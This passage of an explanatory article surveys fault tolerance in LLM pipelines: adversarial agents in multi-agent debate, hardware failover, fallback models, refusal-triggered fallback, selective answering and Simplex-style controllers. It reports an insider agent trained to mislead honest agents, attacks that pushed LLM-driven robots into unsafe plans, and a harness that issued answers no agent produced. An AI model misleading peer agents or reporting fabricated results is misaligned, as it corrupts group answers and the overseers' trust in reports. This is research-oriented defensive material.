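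Discarding messages can split a network. If each agent in two clusters has only one link to the other cluster, and every agent may discard one neighbour's messages, all the links between the clusters can disappear and the clusters may settle on different answers. Lee and colleagues therefore require a network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Some link then always survives, and information can still spread from at least one agent to all the others.

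They also assume that each reliable agent has at most F faulty neighbours. Under these assumptions, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee applies only to scores, so its value depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of the strong honest agents in fully connected groups, before and after six rounds of discussion. Each group had four strong agents. The first three groups also had two weaker honest agents and one adversary, and the last had three adversaries.

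| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-4o mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

SAC mostly limited the damage from discussion. In the last group, all four strong agents solved every problem alone, so a plain vote among the seven agents would have scored 100%, but discussion under SAC lowered that to 93%. SAC also takes 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven for a vote. With smaller open-weight models, discussion did help, raising the strong agents' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 68% to 72%.

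These adversaries didn't try to argue well. Unlike independent voters, agents in a debate see each other's answers, and *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that eloquent wrong arguments can defeat sound reasoning. An honest agent that accepts such an argument then spreads it, so the number of agents giving wrong answers can grow during the discussion.

*Persuasion from Within* (2026) tested groups containing an insider trained to mislead the other agents. The insider reduced the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. Accuracy under attack rose to 32.3% with CP-WBFT, 36.8% with SAC, and 46.1% with W-MSR, a method from the same family as the trimming filter. Training the honest agents against earlier versions of the insider raised it to 68.8%. Resistance to persuasion seems to depend more on the agents themselves than on the rule for combining their answers.

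### When an answer can be checked

An agent can sometimes judge a message by its content, unlike a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem, who can't tell from the word "retreat" whether the commander sent it. If one of seven agents claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, any honest agent can multiply the two numbers and accept the answer, even if the other five disagree. When agents can check an answer themselves, the proportion of faulty agents hardly matters, as long as the right answer reaches the honest ones.

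If the check is imperfect, the proportion of faulty agents matters again, because each extra faulty agent, like each retry, gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If a check passes 20% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all six of six different wrong answers only 26% of the time (0.8^6).

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, a design that handles agreement and quality separately. Worker agents write answers independently, and a signed broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluator agents receive the same answers. The evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and the software combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 16, 17 and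 18 out of 20 and two faulty ones give it 0, the average is 10.2 but the median is 16. The design needs an honest majority among both the workers and the evaluators, and the honest evaluators still have to judge well.

Checking answers also doesn't determine which of two correct ones to use. Two delivery plans may both meet every requirement, but the van and the warehouse have to follow the same one. DecentLLMs breaks ties with a fixed calculation on the text of the answers. Every honest evaluator gets the same result because they all start from the same list of answers.

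## What should a pipeline do when it cannot deliver full service?

A pipeline can lose a chip, a model or a whole provider, or its group of agents may run out of time before agreeing. Graceful degradation requires developers to decide in advance what service the pipeline will still deliver. Users lose least if the same model keeps running on the remaining hardware, and usually lose more if the pipeline switches to another model, passes the case to a person or hands control to a simple program.

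### Seven GPUs out of eight

Many models are too large for one GPU. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU in a group holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs combine their partial results in every layer. If one of eight fails, the other seven can't produce any tokens, because each layer lacks an eighth of its weights. The failed GPU's share of the KV cache is also lost. The server can reload the weights from storage, but unless it has a copy of the cache, it has to process the text of every unfinished request again.

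Standard serving software runs such groups only with one, two, four or eight GPUs. A server that loses one of eight therefore drops to four and leaves three healthy GPUs idle. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses all seven. The 2026 conference version renames it *RaidServe*.

In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's KV cache comes in eight equal parts, one for each group of attention heads, so seven GPUs cannot divide it evenly. One GPU must take two parts, so its memory fills first and the others wait for it. RaidServe gives the extra part to a different GPU in each layer. This lowers the largest share from two parts per layer to an average of 8/7, so the same memory can hold up to 1.75 times as much cache.

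Rotation evens out memory, but in each layer one GPU would still do twice as much attention work as the others. RaidServe therefore gives each GPU one part and copies the eighth part's weights to all seven GPUs. Each GPU does the eighth part's work for a different set of requests.

The researchers tested RaidServe by simulating failures across 64 GPUs, using one eight-GPU machine to stand in for eight such machines. Its average throughput was 1.28 times that of standard software for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.71 times for Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral gained more because it doesn't fit on four GPUs, so under standard software a single failure stops the whole machine. RaidServe achieved 95% of the throughput expected if speed fell exactly in proportion to the number of working GPUs for Llama, and 92% for Mixtral.

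RaidServe also copies the KV cache to the machine's main memory during normal operation. In a test with one failed GPU, this cut the time to restore the lost state from 22 seconds to 0.53 seconds. Loading only the missing weights cut it further, to 0.12 seconds.

### Moving a half-finished answer

If a whole machine fails, another one can finish its answers. NVIDIA's *Request Migration Architecture* describes how this works in Dynamo, the company's software for serving models on many machines. Dynamo records the tokens generated for each request. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, the answer may have up to 500, and the machine fails after generating 300. Dynamo sends the 2,300 tokens to a healthy machine as a new prompt and lowers the answer limit to 200. The user sees a pause and then the rest of the answer.

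Saving those 300 tokens matters because a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon*, calculate the delay when a server saves nothing. If a model has L layers and fails at the end of token i, the delay is approximately

restart time + L × (prefill time per layer) + i × L × (decoding time per layer)

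By the Tarragon researchers' measurements of a 32-layer model, a failure at token 1,000 causes a delay of about 43 seconds (24 + 0.05 + 18.6). More than 18 of those seconds are spent regenerating text that the user may already have read. Their system, Tarragon, saves the KV cache continuously and keeps spare weights in unused GPU memory. It cut delays from about 64 seconds to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds.

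When a request moves to a new machine, the rest of the reply may differ from what the first machine would have written, because sampling is random and different hardware can round differently. This seldom matters for ordinary prose, but migration can break structured output. When an application requires JSON, the server tracks its position in the format and allows only tokens that fit there. According to NVIDIA's *Request Migration*, the new machine reads the half-finished JSON as context but starts tracking from the beginning, so it may write a second object inside the first. Dynamo therefore doesn't migrate such requests and returns an error instead. Migration is off by default, so an operator has to enable it before the first failure.

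### Running with missing experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek V3 uses 8 of 256 experts for each token. Operators spread the experts over many chips, so losing one of 32 chips can remove 1/32 of the experts and leave the rest of the model intact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, tested what happens if a model keeps running without the missing experts. They blocked some of DeepSeek V3's experts, so the router chose the next-best ones, and ran standard tests. In one condition they blocked the experts that each test used most, to imitate the worst case, and in the other they blocked experts at regular intervals. The table shows scores in percent.

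| Experts lost | Average, most-used | Average, evenly spaced | GSM8K, most-used | GSM8K, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1/32 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| 1/8 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| 1/4 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| 1/2 | 54.2 | 63.1 | 11.1 | 52.3 |

Losing one expert in 32 made almost no difference, and the small rise on GSM8K is probably noise. Losing a quarter of the most-used experts lowered the average by less than six points but halved the mathematics score. Most of the other tests are multiple-choice, where a damaged model can still pick a plausible option. Multi-step arithmetic gives it more chances to go wrong.

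Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, object to running with missing experts because users would no longer get the model they asked for. Their system first restores every expert on the remaining GPUs, from spare copies or from main memory. After one failure, service paused for 11 seconds, and for another 8 when the repaired GPU rejoined. With a full restart, service was down until 348 seconds into the test. Requests in progress when the GPU failed were still lost, and clients had to resend them.

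Spare copies make this quick even after many failures. LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek V3.2 on 32 GPUs with 256 spare experts. Whether one GPU failed or 16, the interruption lasted between 6 and 7 seconds. The model stayed complete, and throughput afterwards was roughly proportional to the number of GPUs left, at 5,552 tokens per second after one failure and 2,825 after 16.

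Some evidence supports Sun and colleagues' caution. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied servers that use fewer experts per token to save time, not because any experts have failed. This made three of the nine models noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests, although their MMLU scores fell by less than two points. A damaged model could therefore pass an accuracy test and still have lost some of its safety training.

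A pipeline can also combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues needed 10.2 seconds to resume without the missing experts, compared with 83.1 seconds for a restart and about 53 seconds for loading the experts onto a chip reassigned from other work. They suggest resuming at once and loading the experts in the background, so that accuracy would be reduced for only about a minute.

### Another model is not a replica

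When a model is completely unavailable because its provider has an outage or has retired it, a pipeline can send its requests to a different model. In classical fault tolerance, replicas give the same output for the same input, so the rest of the system doesn't need to know which one responded. A fallback model, however, has different tendencies, limits and weaknesses from the original model, which the surrounding software was built for.

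A replacement model needs the conversation so far. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) interrupted 750 conversations and switched each to another provider. When their software forwarded the whole history, the new model recalled an earlier fact in 99.2% of cases, compared with almost none for a baseline that forwarded only the last message. This comparison exaggerates the method's advantage because, by their own account, existing gateways resend the identical request, which normally includes the history already. Both authors work for Metriqual, which runs its own gateway.

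In a stress test, 100 conversations switched to the second provider at once and retried at fixed intervals. The retries kept that provider above its rate limit, so it rejected them all. The remedy is to double the wait after each attempt and add a random amount, so that the retries spread out.

Requests that worked with one model may fail with another. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found replacement models that rejected a customised temperature or the old name for the output limit. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the application failed silently because error handlers turned the provider's error message into something that looked like a result. One application, which identified dog breeds from photographs, answered "Golden Retriever" every time, hiding the outage just as the harness did when it issued answers no agent had produced.

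Even a better model can break a pipeline by formatting its answers differently. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models on an instruction-following test. With the latest version change, the score fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking but only 0.04 under lenient marking. Nearly all the loss therefore came from formatting details that a person might ignore but a program reading the output might not.

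Prompts also need adjusting for a fallback model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) points out that developers can't evaluate a new model fairly with a prompt tuned for the old one. At the software firm Tursio, moving the prompts to a new model version took a couple of months the first time and a couple of weeks once the firm had a procedure, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). A fallback model is therefore of little use in an hour-long outage unless developers have already tested it with its own prompts.

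A fallback model from the same family as the original can make the same mistakes. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested programming assistants on prompts likely to make them recommend software packages that don't exist. When a small Llama model failed, the pipeline tried a much larger Llama, which succeeded in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same package names. A model from another company might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

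Users may not notice that they are getting a weaker service. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tested pipelines that try a small model first and pass hard questions to a large one. When the large model was unavailable, the best pipeline's score fell from 0.72 to 0.66. In one pipeline, about 61% of requests hit a recorded failure, yet every pipeline returned answers to at least 99% of requests. An operator who monitors only whether answers arrive would miss the drop in score.

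### When the first model refuses

A refusal is a decision about the request, and a pipeline that treats it as an outage could pass a dangerous request from model to model until one complies. Anthropic allows fallback after some refusals but controls where the request may go. If the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a request, the API can retry it with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals are both labeled "refusal", so the software has to read a second field to tell them apart.

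According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's apps switch models automatically when Opus 5 declines a request, but developers have to turn the feature on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the automatic version doesn't work for batch requests or through Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. A pipeline that passes its tests on one platform may therefore have no fallback on another.

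Readers of the results should also know which model produced them. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records the model that produced each reply. Otherwise, a test of one model could include answers from another without anyone noticing.

### Answering less often

If no available model can be trusted with a question, the pipeline can decline to answer it, which researchers call selective prediction. The pipeline gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score below a threshold. The share of questions it still answers is called coverage.

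Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on 10, and in each group its confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. In the last column, a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses three and a withheld answer scores zero.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of given answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
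| 30% | 100% | 77 | 23 | 77% | 8 |
| 60% | 90% | 74 | 16 | 82% | 26 |
| 80% | 70% | 62 | 8 | 89% | 38 |
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 32 |

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining earns zero, then answering with confidence p earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The pipeline should therefore answer only above 75% confidence when c = 3, and only above 95% when c = 19.

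The calculation requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration isn't enough, because a model that reports 77% confidence on every question in the example is perfectly calibrated even though its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Current scores separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right and the pipeline withholds the 20% with the lowest scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.65, like several in the comparison of 17, raises the accuracy of the delivered answers to about 83%. A detector with BEACON's 0.82 raises it to about 88%, and a perfect detector would raise it to 100%.

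Training affects how willing a model is to decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two OpenAI models from that year on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. A test that counts only right answers would still rank the older model slightly higher. OpenAI argues that models have learned to guess because tests give no credit for declining.

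Withheld questions often go to a person, so the threshold also affects how many staff the service needs. With 1,000 cases a day, the 80% threshold in the table sends 300 to staff. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day, mostly on hard cases. If the model fails completely, staff receive all 1,000 cases, or about 167 hours of work. Handing cases to people can therefore work when the model is occasionally uncertain, but it works during an outage only if the service has enough staff or the cases can wait.

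### A simple controller in reserve

A robot or an industrial plant often can't wait for a person. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture for such systems. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller does the job well but is too complex to verify.
- A baseline controller does it less well but is simple enough to verify.
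- A switch watches the system and gives control to the baseline if the advanced controller brings it close to danger.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

Unlike voting, Simplex doesn't need several versions that make different mistakes. The system stays safe even if the advanced controller is always wrong, as long as the baseline and the switch work. This makes Simplex attractive for language models, whose mistakes are hard to predict and often shared.

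The switch has to act while the baseline can still recover, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and the baseline can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Stopping takes 2²/(2 × 1), or 2 metres. But suppose the switch checks only every half second, and the advanced controller could speed the robot up by 1 metre per second every second between checks. By the next check, the robot could have covered 1.125 metres and reached 2.5 metres per second, and stopping from that speed takes another 3.125 metres. The switch must therefore hand control to the baseline if the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the wall is less than 4.25 metres away at a check.

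A language model that takes several seconds to reply can't be part of such a switch, though it can choose where the robot should go. The switch also depends on its sensors. If a faulty sensor reports the wall as a metre farther away than it is, even a verified controller will brake too late.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a related design, RoboGuard, in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. A language model that the user can't prompt turns general safety rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings. Conventional software then checks a plan written by another language model and changes it where it breaks a constraint. In tests with deliberate attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. It isn't a pure Simplex system, since a language model writes the constraints, and the conventional software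 won't enforce any constraint that the model leaves out.

### What is the baseline for text?

A robot's baseline can be a program that brakes. Nobody could verify an equivalent baseline for writing, because writing has no exact specification, but developers can choose one with weaker guarantees.

*Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small language model writes the hints. If the model fails, the game shows a generic hint from a template, so players can finish even if the model fails every time. A service that summarizes contracts could likewise show the original contract when a summary fails a check, and a customer-service system could quote the relevant policy word for word. These fallbacks are less convenient than the model's text, but developers can check them in advance.

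Switching in time is easier with text than with a robot, because a draft does no harm until the pipeline sends it. When an agent takes actions, the switch should act before an irreversible step such as sending an email, just as a robot must brake while it still has room to stop.

### When stopping does harm

Many designs treat stopping as the safe choice, like the railway signals that turned red when two programs disagreed. But an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and neither can an agent that has cancelled a traveller's old flight and not yet booked the new one. If the agent stops then, the traveller has no ticket. Its baseline has to finish a minimal version of the job, for example by booking any acceptable flight or alerting a person who can book one.

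Developers can reduce this problem by marking where an agent can safely stop and ordering the steps so that stopping is dangerous at only a few points. For example, an agent changing a flight could book the new one before cancelling the old one. It would risk paying for two tickets, but a refund is easier to get than a seat on a full plane.

Stopping can also cost more than the failures it prevents. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would cause a loss of £4,000, and a detector catches it but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless decisions. If each stop costs £50, the roughly 100 false alarms per 10,000 decisions cost about £5,000, more than the £4,000 saved. A cheaper response, such as asking for confirmation, could make the same detector worthwhile.

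### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within them or in their environment, particularly when they interact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, but few ordinary chatbots.

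The article lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, but doesn't require it. It doesn't specify a number of copies, a recovery time or a minimum level of reduced service. For systems that continue to learn after release, it does require measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs become inputs for later operations.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 doesn't require redundant parts to fail independently, so a provider could present two copies of the same model as redundancy even though they would share most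 of their mistakes.
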